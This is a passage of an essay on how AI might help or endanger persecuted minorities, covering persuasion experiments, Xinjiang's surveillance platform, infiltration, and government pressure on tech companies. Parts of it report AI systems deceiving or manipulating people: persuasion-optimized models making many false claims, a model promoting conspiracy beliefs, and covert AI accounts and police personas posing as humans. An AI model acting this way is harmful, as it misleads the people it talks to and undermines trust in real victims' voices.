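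Manekin and Mitts suspected that the public sees minority protesters as violent even when they are peaceful. In their first experiment, 2,269 Americans and 3,063 Israelis read an invented news story about a protest. The researchers randomly varied who the protesters were and whether they marched, blocked traffic or destroyed property. Readers rated on a scale from 0 to 10 how violent the protest was and how much it needed police action.

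On average, American readers rated protests by Black people 0.24 points more violent than the same protests by white people, whose peaceful marches scored 2.8. In Israel, protests by Ethiopian Jews scored 0.43 points higher than those by other Jews, and protests by Arab citizens scored 0.62 points higher. Readers also rated Arab protesters' need for policing almost a full point higher. The protesters' identity made the most difference when they were peaceful, and it affected the ratings of readers from the majority but not those of readers from minorities.

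A second experiment, run in June 2020 during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, involved 3,013 Americans and 3,465 Israelis. To American readers, white people marching against racism seemed no more violent than white people marching against layoffs, but Black people marching against racism did seem more violent. Mentioning the protesters' commitment to nonviolence in the story helped white Americans and Arab Israelis but did not clearly help Black Americans or Ethiopian Israelis. An AI can write a minority's statement of peaceful intent very well, but many readers may not believe it.

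These effects are real but modest. Being Black raised the violence rating by about a quarter of a point, while destroying police cars raised it by 3.4 points. An effect that small can't explain most of the gap between success rates of 50% and 21%.

The historical comparison is also less certain than it looks. Dollbaum, Borbáth and Dollbaum (2023), in *A Comment on Manekin & Mitts 2022*, found that almost 80% of the rows in the data were duplicates. When they combined the rows for each campaign, the finding that nonviolence helps excluded groups less than other groups was no longer statistically significant. They confirmed the direction of the survey results, but fewer of them were significant after they reweighted the samples to match each country's population.

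In *Resistance is Not Futile*, Bivens and Thurber (2026) used new data on which groups took part as campaigns changed. Campaigns made up only of excluded groups still succeeded less often than those made up only of privileged ones. But minorities did better with nonviolent tactics than with violent ones. A minority therefore has good reason to stay peaceful, though it should not expect the success rate of a national uprising.

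The American civil rights movement shows how a small group can still win. Black Americans were about a tenth of the population. Stephan and Chenoweth's data leave the movement out because it did not try to overthrow the government or secede. In March 1965, state troopers beat peaceful marchers in Selma, Alabama, in front of television cameras, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act five months later. The marchers won without outnumbering Alabama's police because they persuaded people elsewhere who could overrule Alabama. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that the Democratic vote rose by about 2% in counties near nonviolent Black-led protests in the 1960s and early 1970s. Violent protests pushed white voters toward the Republicans, probably by enough to decide the 1968 election.

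### Persuading the majority

Persuasion is the most promising way for a minority to make up for being outnumbered. In the contest model, each person who stops supporting the persecution reduces the state's effort, and each person who helps the minority increases the minority's effort. A small group could never talk to millions of people individually before, but an AI can talk to all of them at once.

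In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the experiment that drew attention to AI persuasion. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Each person then debated GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had thought evidence could almost never change such people's minds.

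Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations with the models changed people's opinions considerably more than a written message did, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. The researchers estimated that a model optimized for persuasion would move opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. It persuaded mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims and evidence. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and in the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the factual claims were wrong.

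Loyalties are harder to change than opinions on policy. Hause Lin and colleagues had AIs argue for candidates before real elections. A pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters about four points out of 100 toward Harris, and effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points.

Less research deals with prejudice. Costello and colleagues ran an experiment with the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, on more than 1,200 Americans who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories. Talking to an AI reduced their belief by about a sixth, and participants who had disliked Jews came to view them somewhat more favorably. This is encouraging because persecutors often justify themselves with false stories, which an AI can patiently refute.

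But prejudice doesn't always rest on a factual mistake. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested conversations between human canvassers and nearly 7,000 voters about undocumented immigrants and transgender people. When canvassers listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters, prejudice fell slightly, and the effect lasted at least four months. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. An AI has no personal experience of persecution to share. It could invent a story, but if the public found out, people would be less likely to believe real victims. It might do more good by coaching members of the minority for these conversations, although they would have to identify themselves to strangers.

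Listeners may also dismiss an AI that speaks for a weaker party. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 96 people in Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In some groups, an AI paraphrased the junior's objections and presented them anonymously. The seniors discounted these messages because they came from a machine, and the juniors felt less safe than without AI. Across all the groups, 80% of decisions followed the seniors' wishes. These were office exercises, and the junior was a minority only in rank. Costello's participants also knew they were talking to an AI, yet many changed their minds, so people may resist an AI's arguments more when they have authority to defend.

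People in experiments are paid to listen, but a real campaign has to get their attention. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one American voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, mostly to get the voter's attention, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. In a country with 20 million adults, 5% of them in the minority, persuading a tenth of the majority at $60 each would cost $114 million, or $114 for every adult in the minority. A fairly prosperous group could raise that. But the estimate assumes that the group can buy advertisements freely, and some of the people it persuaded would soon return to their old opinion. Others would hide their new opinion, as Kuran's model predicts, and keep supporting the government in public.

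### Persuasion by the state

The state can use the same methods to promote hatred. In research published in 2026, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. The model was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and people liked it better when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A minority facing false accusations therefore has an advantage in an honest debate, but a persecuting government has no reason to restrict its AI to accurate information. A later conversation with the model also corrected the new beliefs, but this helps only if people are free to have that conversation.

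AI also saves the state labor in spreading propaganda. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on a secret Myanmar military operation on Facebook. They built large audiences with fan pages for pop stars and other celebrities, then used the pages to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Models can now write the posts and answer the comments, so a similar operation would need far fewer people.

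Propaganda works best on people who already partly agree with it. Maja Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio broadcasts increased antisemitic acts in parts of Germany with a history of antisemitism, but reduced them where antisemitism had historically been weak. If a majority already supports the persecution, the government only has to maintain that support.

A government that controls the media can also prevent the minority from replying. Alabama's officials could not stop the national networks from showing what happened in Selma. In the case of Xinjiang, Chinese officials decide what the country's television shows about the Uyghurs, and censors can remove a post or block a chatbot that contradicts the government's version. That version may also reach people through chatbots the government doesn't run. Hannah Waight and colleagues found that text from Chinese state media appears in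 models' training data, and that commercial models describe China's government more favorably when people ask in Chinese.

The minority's best opportunities are therefore abroad and in countries where the press is still free. AI translation helps exiles make their case to foreign voters, who may push their own governments to act.

### Infiltration

A movement that looks for allies has to admit people it doesn't know, and some of them may work for the police. Chenoweth notes that governments often infiltrate movements to divide them or provoke them into violence. Provocation is especially damaging to a minority that the public already expects to be violent. The FBI had informants throughout the civil rights and Black Power movements. It also wanted activists to know they were being watched. A 1970 memo recommended more interviews with dissidents to convince them there was "an FBI agent behind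 every mailbox".

Infiltrating a group used to require an officer who could pass as a member and spend most of their time on it, but online it may require only a convincing account. *404 Media* reported in 2025 that Massive Blue was selling American police AI personas that could chat with suspects, including one designed as a "radicalized" protester. A county in Arizona agreed to pay $360,000 for a package that included 50 personas, or $7,200 each. At the time of the report, the product had not led to any known arrests.

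Another case suggests that such accounts can go unnoticed. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum over four months. The accounts claimed false identities, including that of a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. According to the researchers, no user suspected that they were AI. People in a persecuted group would probably be more suspicious than the forum's users, but they also want to welcome anyone who seems to share their troubles.

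AI translation lets people infiltrate a group without knowing its language, just as the operator who approached people in Syria did not need to know Arabic. Rarely written languages such as Rohingya still offer some protection, because a model may get the slang wrong.

AI can also make a successful infiltrator more dangerous. Gladstein recommends an "organizational brain", an idea he credits to Jack Dorsey's company Block. In this system, an AI collects a group's meeting transcripts, staff updates and messages so that its leaders can ask it about anything. An informant who got into the system could ask who attended each meeting over the past year. A group that uses one should restrict what each member can ask, and probably leave names out of the transcripts.

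The group could have its own AI screen newcomers by checking their stories for contradictions. But police spies are rare, so the minority would face the same problem that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe for dictators. Suppose that four of 400 newcomers work for the police and the AI judges 90% of people correctly. It will probably catch three or four of the spies but also accuse about 40 honest people. About eleven in twelve of the accused will be innocent, and the group may lose many of them.

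Meeting newcomers in person is a better check, though it exposes the member who goes. Splitting into small groups also limits how many people a spy can identify. Two spies in a single chat of 400 people can identify everyone in it, but if those people are in 40 separate groups of ten, the spies can identify at most 18 others. A congregation that only wants to worship can organize this way. A campaign for allies will find it harder, because a stranger who asks to join could be a police officer or the first sympathetic person from the majority to get in touch.

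## Arrest, punishment for using protective tools, and threats to relatives

Once the police have identified someone they want to arrest, they can wait outside her house instead of defeating her software. Her AI can lock her phone, call a lawyer and tell her family what has happened, but she still has to go with the officers. Her arrest also weakens the rest of her group's defense, because she can contribute very little work or money from a cell.

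ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes the case of Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student whom police in Xinjiang held in a camp after she used a VPN to reach her university's websites. After her release, she could sometimes get through checkpoints outside her home precinct by claiming to have forgotten her ID and acting like a rich student from the Han majority. One day in the summer of 2019, she forgot to pretend, scanned her ID at a mall, and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded, and the guards pulled her aside.

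### From a flag to a camp

Many of Xinjiang's checkpoints feed data to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects information about residents and flags people for the police to investigate. In 2018, the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officers use with the platform and hired a security company in Berlin to reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the findings.

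The central system uses data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and records of parcels and electricity use. When it finds something irregular, such as a person using a phone registered to someone else, it sends an officer an "investigative mission" with that person's details. The officer questions the person or their relatives, may search the phone, and records in the app whether the person seems suspicious. Officials can then send the person to a camp without involving a court.

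Human Rights Watch couldn't access the central system, but much of it seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. Xinjiang's mass detentions therefore didn't depend on anything like today's AI.

The rules covered much of ordinary life. The app listed 35 types of people for special attention, including those who seldom used their front door and those whose household used too much electricity. If each type had an independent 3% chance of fitting an innocent person, about two-thirds of innocent people would fit at least one. A personal AI could have warned its user about some of these rules, but it would have had trouble helping her avoid them all.

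The clearest figures come from the *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2019), part of the China Cables leak that ICIJ published. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, arrested 706 on criminal grounds and put 2,096 under surveillance.

Another 5,508 people, more than a fifth of those flagged, avoided detention at least for a while. According to the bulletin, some people had moved away, some used phones or papers in other people's names, and officials couldn't find others. The bulletin describes university students and public employees as "difficult to handle". Regional officials responded by ordering searches for the missing.

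The best figures on the IJOP are from 2017 and 2018, but the system is probably still in use. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, describes it in the present tense as central to surveillance in Xinjiang. The group writes that the technology often flags people without a human making the decision, though in the leaked records officials made the final decision to detain. The company that built the IJOP also supplied a version to the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims, according to a procurement document from January 2020. The contract was worth about 281 million yuan (roughly $40 million).

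Other Chinese regions have bought similar technology. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study of more than 300,000 procurement records that covers surveillance in Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong as well as Xinjiang.

### Protective tools as evidence

The IJOP app labeled 51 internet tools as suspicious, including VPNs, WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage, which comes with every iPhone. Officers who checked phones also looked for "software that few people use". One man had WhatsApp on his phone when he returned to Xinjiang from abroad. He told the police it had come with the phone, and they asked for the receipt. His wife sent it, but the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

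Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyzes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Some were detained for using a VPN or Skype. Mali's surveillance platform, which also flags VPN users, could support the same kind of policing.

The police also treated avoiding technology as suspicious. The IJOP app flagged people who had given up their smartphones, and the Aksu list mentions people who repeatedly switched their phones off. An AI that told its user to leave her phone at home could have drawn police attention to her.

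The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people weigh punishment roughly as they weigh other costs. On that view, someone will use a forbidden tool only if:

benefit of the tool > chance of getting caught × penalty

Suppose a year in a camp would harm a teacher 100 times as much as a year of using a VPN would benefit her. The VPN is worth the risk only if her chance of getting caught that year is below 1%. At 0.5%, the expected harm is half the benefit, so she keeps the VPN. If the police start using AI that raises the chance to 5%, the expected harm is five times the benefit, so she deletes the VPN even though it still works.

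The police could get the same result without AI by making the penalty ten times as severe, but long sentences require prisons and guards, while better detection may require only a software update. The teacher's own AI could help by disguising the VPN, but it would have to keep the risk below 1% however much police detection improved.

The risk in Xinjiang was probably much higher than that. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) reports that police in Urumqi searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times over nine months in 2017 and 2018, looking for 50,000 forbidden files. Urumqi had 3.5 million residents, so if each phone belonged to a different person, the police searched about a third of the city, around nine times each. At a one-in-three chance of getting caught, keeping a forbidden recording would be worthwhile only if the penalty was less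 than three times the benefit.

The calculation should count only the risk that a tool adds. An official told Human Rights Watch that once there were arrest quotas, he and his colleagues detained people for arguing or being lazy. If the police detain 10% of a village regardless of what is on people's phones, and 10.5% of its VPN users, the VPN adds only half a percentage point of risk and the teacher should keep it. Arbitrary arrests frighten everyone, but they give people less reason to avoid any particular tool. If the police became better at detecting who uses a tool, avoiding it would be worthwhile again.

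People would give up VPNs at different levels of risk. A journalist who values the VPN 20 times as much as the teacher does would keep it until her risk reached 20%. As casual users leave, people the police particularly want make up a larger share of the remaining users, so finding a VPN on somebody's phone becomes stronger evidence that the owner is one of them.

### Rare and common tools

The number of majority users matters for the same reason. In a country with a 5% minority, if a fifth of the minority and one in a thousand of the majority use a certain secure messenger, the minority accounts for 91% of its users. A list of those users would be nearly as useful to the police as a list of the minority's members. If 80% of both groups use the messenger, only 5% of its users belong to the minority, so someone on the list is no more likely to belong to it than anyone else in the country.

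Dissidents who use an assistant built for activists therefore take a risk they would avoid by using one that millions of people use for recipes and homework. An ordinary messenger with good encryption may also be safer than one with slightly stronger encryption that hardly anybody has.

But a tool's popularity protects its users less when the state already knows who belongs to the persecuted group. Zapya, a Chinese file-sharing app, had more than 450 million downloads worldwide, and 1.8 million Uyghurs in Xinjiang were using it by June 2017. ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs ‘One by One’ for Using a Mobile App* quotes the order to investigate those users individually. A computer scientist from Urumqi spent two 30-day periods in detention for downloading the app.

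The police could also punish people differently for using the same tool. In December 2018, police in Guangdong fined a man 1,000 yuan, about $145, for using a VPN. Police in Xinjiang can treat a Uyghur's VPN as a reason to detain him, even though many Han Chinese use VPNs too.

### Threats to relatives

People who leave the country can install whatever they like, but many have parents or siblings who stayed. A woman on the Aksu list, whom Human Rights Watch refers to as Ms. T, came under suspicion for receiving four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

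Freedom House, an American research group, counted 1,219 physical incidents of transnational repression, such as killings, abductions and unlawful deportations, by 48 governments from 2014 through 2024. The count excludes threats to relatives, which Freedom House calls "coercion by proxy" and which are probably far more common. For its 2025 *China Targets* investigation, ICIJ and its partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom the Chinese authorities had targeted. Half said officials had also intimidated or interrogated their relatives back home. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the share among all exiles could be quite different.

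Citizen Lab has interviewed exiles from many countries, including 85 women for its 2024 study *No Escape*. Digital threats make exiles afraid and isolated and lead some to censor themselves or leave activism, according to earlier interviews summarized in *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應*.

Threats to relatives can deter the teacher even if she moves abroad. If she values her brother's freedom as much as her own, and the police can arrest him for what she writes, emigrating doesn't reduce the penalty. An AI that keeps her writing anonymous protects him too, because the police don't know whose brother to arrest, but if it fails, they can arrest him in her place.

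Some exiles keep speaking out even after police detain their relatives. In early 2018, police in Xinjiang detained more than 20 relatives of Gulchehra Hoja, who was reporting on the camps for Radio Free Asia in Washington. She continued her work. HRIC, a group that monitors human rights in China, reported another case in which police detained a student who had come home from abroad to see his family. His mother went on speaking publicly about him despite threats from the authorities.

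Others try to protect their families by ending contact with them. Ferkat Jawdat, a Uyghur software engineer in the United States, told ICIJ that Uyghurs abroad had stopped talking to loved ones in Xinjiang. This may keep the relatives safer, but it damages the community the exiles are trying to preserve. Encrypting calls doesn't help much when a police officer may be sitting beside the person who answers.

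### What force costs the state

Visiting and guarding people takes far more labor than flagging them. From 2014, Xinjiang's government sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents. One official admitted to Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues could not finish their checks if they took them seriously. When the IJOP lost track of a villager, the officials would ask whether he had been working in the fields and record that everything was fine.

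Such laziness protects people, and AI could reduce it. The app already logged officers' locations and scored their work. A language model could detect that an official had written the same excuse for forty households, or that a villager's phone had been in another town when he was supposedly in the fields.

A large country can afford to persecute a small minority intensively, particularly when most of its members live in one region. Adrian Zenz calculated that Xinjiang's security spending nearly doubled in 2017, to about 58 billion yuan. This was about 5% of the region's economy but only 0.07% of China's.

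Foreign sanctions have put some pressure on the Chinese government. The United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese police bodies and companies over repression in Xinjiang in 2019, and sanctioned the region's party secretary in 2020. But C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found government documents from 2024 and 2025 that refer to American and Taiwanese technology in Xinjiang data-center projects. In *China* (2026), Human Rights Watch still called for a stronger international response after a decade of repression.

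China can also make it harder to help exiles. In August 2026, the Buenos Aires city legislature canceled the venue for a human rights conference after the Chinese ambassador complained that Uyghur activists would attend. Pousadela (2026) writes in *Transnational Repression* that the organizers found another venue at the last minute.

### Leaving in time

Fleeing can put a person beyond the reach of the local police, but governments often try to prevent it. Officials in Xinjiang were confiscating Muslims' passports by November 2016, months before the mass detentions began. The IJOP app flagged people who suddenly sold their belongings and moved, especially with their whole family. People already abroad were not necessarily safe. Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019) recounts that Egypt deported at least 12 Uyghur students at China's request in July 2017. Chinese officials also had a list of 4,341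 people who had applied for documents at Chinese consulates, and orders to arrest them as soon as they entered China.

Even democracies can't guarantee exiles' safety. In 2026, a British court sentenced a former Border Force officer to ten years in prison and a retired Hong Kong policeman to eight for spying on Hong Kong activists in Britain. HRIC reports that they had used British immigration databases to track dissidents. Safeguard Defenders, another human rights group, found that official Chinese guidance on bringing back alleged fugitives lists kidnapping as one method. Still, most exiles are far safer in London than they would be in Urumqi.

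AI could help people decide when to leave the country by combining news of passport recalls, arrests and new laws. No published study appears to show that such a warning has helped members of a persecuted group leave in time. The nearest evidence comes from the war in Syria, where the company Hala Systems used observers, sensors and software to predict air strikes and warn civilians. The company estimated that its warnings reduced casualties by 20–30% in heavily bombed areas. But people there needed only minutes to reach a shelter, while a family may need months to emigrate. If the warning is wrong, the family gives up its home and jobs needlessly.

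Human warnings have saved many people. In September 1943, the German diplomat Georg Duckwitz revealed the date of a planned roundup of Denmark's Jews. Danes hid them, and boats carried about 7,200 to Sweden, which had offered to take them in. The Germans caught fewer than 500. The warning worked because much of the non-Jewish population was willing to help and Sweden was a short boat trip away.

More than half of Germany's Jews emigrated between 1933 and the outbreak of war in 1939. Johannes Buggle and colleagues studied their individual migration histories and found that people judged the danger partly by what happened to their friends and relatives and by whether those people left. An AI could spread that kind of information faster. But many who wanted to go couldn't get a visa or support themselves abroad. Buggle and colleagues estimated that if other countries had let refugees work after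 the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, 12–20% more Jews would have left Germany between 1936 and 1939.

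## Companies that comply with state demands

Most people who use AI depend on several providers, the companies that control access to a model, app, platform or network. A state can ask any provider to withdraw its service or hand over its records. Cutting a thousand people off from an app may take only one email to the company that distributes it, whereas arresting them would take many police officers.

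| Provider | How it can cut people off | What it can hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or internet company | Block a service, or disconnect a region | Who connected to what, when and roughly where |
| App store | Remove an app, or stop its updates | Who downloaded it |
| Bank or payment company | Decline payment for a subscription | Who paid |
| Platform that hosts accounts | Suspend an account or close a group | Members, posts and login records |
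| Model provider | Ban a user, exclude a country or change the model's answers | The conversations |

Someone who pays for a chatbot on her phone may depend on all five. If each had an independent 5% chance of cutting her off in a given year, she would have a 23% chance of losing access that year.

Governments sometimes compel companies with a law or a court order, as Britain did with its notice to Apple. Licensing can make an order unnecessary, because a phone company is unlikely to refuse a request from the ministry that renews its permit. Governments also control access to their markets. Apple's sales in Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, were about $64 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Even a 1% chance of losing a year of those sales is an expected loss of $640 million, probably far more than Apple earns there from the apps that persecuted groups rely on.

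States can also pressure companies by threatening their employees. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff.

Officials can also pressure a company without using any legal power, which Americans call "jawboning". It is hard to challenge in court because there is no written order to review. In one recent American case, though, officials boasted about what they had done.

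### ICEBlock, Eyes Up and a Chicago Facebook group

As the Trump administration stepped up immigration arrests in 2025, people began sharing information about officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICEBlock, an iPhone app, let users report officers nearby so that others could avoid them. Mark Hodges, whose company is Kreisau Group, created Eyes Up, which stores videos of ICE operations as evidence of possible abuses. Kassandra Rosado, who sells jewelry in the Chicago area, started the Facebook group "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland" in January 2025, when fear of raids was keeping people away from events where she and other small business owners had stalls. By October it had nearly 100,000 members, according to Rosado and Kreisau Group's *Verified Complaint for Civil Rights Violations* (2026).

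These tools didn't depend on AI, but an AI app for the same people would have to go through the same companies.

After CNN reported on the ICEBlock app in June, Attorney General Pam Bondi said its developer "better watch out". On September 24, a gunman attacked an ICE facility in Dallas, and two detainees died. On October 2, the Justice Department contacted Apple about ICEBlock. Apple removed it and similar apps hours later, according to a letter from Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. Eyes Up disappeared from the App Store the next day.

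Bondi told Fox News, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Six days later, she said the government had got both Apple and Google to take down "the ICEBlock apps", although ICEBlock had no Android version.

On October 12, the activist Laura Loomer drew Bondi's attention to Rosado's group. Facebook disabled it within about two days. Bondi wrote that Facebook had acted "following outreach from" her department, and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem also credited Bondi's department.

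Apple told Hodges that information from law enforcement showed Eyes Up was meant to provide officers' locations, which people could use to harm them. It cited a guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". Apple had removed only three apps by American developers under that guideline in 2022, four in 2023 and none in 2024.

In a July 2026 letter explaining its decision to Raskin, Apple called precise information about officers' whereabouts a "potential roadmap for targeted violence" (quoted in Novaknown's *Apple's ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive*, 2026).

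The FBI said the Dallas gunman had researched how to track ICE agents, but it did not say he used ICEBlock or a similar app in the attack. In a letter to Apple, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asserted that he had used ICEBlock. Raskin replied that there was "no evidence" that such apps played a part in the shooting (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents' safety*).

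Apple's reason doesn't fit Eyes Up well, because moderators review every video before it appears, and the officers have usually left long before anyone can look them up. Rosado's group did share current locations, but Facebook told her only that the group had broken its Community Standards "multiple times". Facebook's moderators had found five offending items among thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments, and had told her that these did not count against the group.

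### The injunction and the settlement

In February 2026, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech organization, sued Bondi and Noem on behalf of Rosado and Hodges' company. To win, it had to show that the companies had acted because of the officials' threats rather than on their own judgment. FIRE's *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al* stresses that Apple had reviewed and approved Eyes Up only the month before Bondi's statement to Fox News.

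On April 17, Judge Jorge Alonso found that the government had probably caused the removals. Apple and Google had previously reviewed and accepted the content, they reversed their decisions immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials took credit. He called the officials' statements "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution and ruled that the government had likely violated the First Amendment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment in Getting Apple and Google to Block* (2026) notes that the government had not argued that the content lacked constitutional protection.

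In its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on May 5, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois barred officials from taking any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook over the group or Apple over Eyes Up. It also required the government to notify both companies of the order.

Neither company was a defendant, and the order did not require them to restore anything. The law professor Eric Goldman explains that a judge can't compel them to, because they have an editorial right to choose what they carry (Goldman, in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*). The First Amendment protects both Hodges' right to publish Eyes Up and a platform's right to reject it.

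The government then asked the judge to dismiss the case, but he refused on August 4, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. On November 12, the government agreed to make the injunction permanent, as FIRE's *VICTORY* announced the next day. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) reported the settlement on November 17.

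Apple had already rejected Hodges' appeal. The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) lists Eyes Up's website and Google Play as the places where people can still get the app. Nobody appears to have reported that the app has returned to the App Store or that Facebook has restored the original group.

Removing the app and the group took days, but the lawsuit did not end until 13 months later, with a settlement in November 2026. Goldman had argued in April that the government had already won by sidelining both tools for so long. The settlement came too late to help Chicagoans who wanted to know which streets to avoid in October 2025.

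The removals were also incomplete. Rosado opened a second group on the day Facebook disabled the first, and by February it had about 50,000 members, although moderators had to approve each member. ICEBlock was more vulnerable because it had neither a website nor an Android app. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, expected the removal to end the service eventually, since existing users could keep the app but not update it or move it to a new phone. ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, has sued officials separately.

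Bondi and Noem's boasting made the case much easier to prove. Goldman asks whether the result would have been different if they had only thanked the companies for their help. When an official makes a demand by phone and keeps quiet about it, the people affected have little evidence to take to court.

Some removals may still be unknown. By late September, Apple had not given Raskin a full list of the apps it removed after the Justice Department raised concerns. He had written to the department in February and began asking about Apple's and Google's roles in June, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Expands Investigation into Apple and Google* (2026).

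American law gave Rosado and Hodges a remedy that most persecuted people lack. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) points out that the president whose officials made the threats had condemned jawboning on inauguration day, so the political climate may have mattered less than the courts.

### App removals in Hong Kong, China and Russia

Apple had faced a similar decision in Hong Kong in October 2019 over HKmap.live, an app that showed protesters where the police were. *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, attacked Apple for carrying the app, and Apple removed it within about two days. Apple said people had used it to ambush officers and criminals had used it to find areas without police. The developers said there was no evidence of this. Tsai notes that protesters could still open the map as a website.

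In both countries, Apple reversed its recent approval soon after officials or state media complained, and it gave much the same safety reason. In Hong Kong, however, no court ordered the authorities to stop.

In mainland China, the government can use laws and direct orders to make companies remove apps. Apple told two US senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017 because they broke local law. In April 2024, it removed WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram from the store on the orders of China's internet regulator.

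Some removals have affected particular minorities. Apple took down Quran Majeed, an app for reading the Quran, in October 2021. The developer said the app had nearly a million users in China and that Apple had told the developer its content needed extra paperwork from the authorities. In November 2025, Apple removed Blued and Finka, two of China's most popular gay dating apps, after the regulator ordered it to.

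Russia's regulator got Apple to remove 25 VPN apps in July 2024. By September, the monitoring group GreatFire had found 98 VPN apps missing from the Russian store.

Apple also took down more than 100 AI apps in the summer of 2023, about two weeks before China's rules for chatbots took effect, and told developers that such services needed a permit. iPhone owners in China can't easily get apps from outside Apple's store. Android owners can install an app from a file, but the police may ask why it is on their phone.

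### What Chinese chatbots must do

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

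The rules also ban content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination. But the government decides what counts as such content, and it treats many Uyghurs' accounts of their own persecution as attempts to split the country.

The reporting rule is more dangerous for users than a refusal. If a provider discovers that someone is using its chatbot for illegal activity, it has to take action against the user, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. Chinese services generally require a phone number, which is linked to an identity card. Suppose a Hui mother asks a chatbot to plan secret Quran lessons for her children in a province that forbids such lessons. The chatbot may refuse, and the company may then have to report her.

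The measures apply only to services offered to the public, so an organization that builds a model for its own staff doesn't have to follow them. A police office can therefore ask its internal model detailed questions about Uyghur activists that a public chatbot would refuse to answer.

### Regional bans

A foreign chatbot would be safer for this mother in one respect, because its maker doesn't have to report her to the Chinese police. But the leading American companies don't offer their chatbots in China or Iran. OpenAI began blocking developers' connections from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China. It argued that the Chinese government could force such companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services.

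American AI companies exclude Iran partly because of US sanctions. In September 2022, during the protests over Mahsa Amini's death in custody, the US Treasury relaxed the sanctions so that companies could offer Iranians more communication tools and cloud services. Iranians who want to use the main American chatbots still have to get around the companies' own restrictions.

These bans didn't stop the Chinese and Iranian security offices in Anthropic's September report from using Claude. A Uyghur in Urumqi would need a VPN to use it, and could be sent to a camp for using one. He would often also need a foreign phone number and bank card. A security officer can use a VPN with his superiors' approval and charge the subscription to a front company.

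The officer can also keep trying after a failure. If each attempt to open an account has a 10% chance of success, a person who dares to try only once will probably fail, but an office that tries 50 times has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one account. It can then use that account to investigate thousands of people.

Regional bans have some value for minorities because they let a provider close an account without first proving that its owner works for the police, and they force state offices to spend time replacing closed accounts. Opening Claude to everyone in China would help many dissidents, but it would also let security offices hide among millions of ordinary customers. A provider could try to admit exiles' relatives or known human rights groups by name, but it would then hold a list that the state would want.

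### Demands for chat records

Companies have helped governments identify dissidents before. In 2004, the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a summary of a party directive about the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre to a website abroad. Yahoo's Hong Kong subsidiary gave the authorities information that helped them identify him. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he served more than eight.

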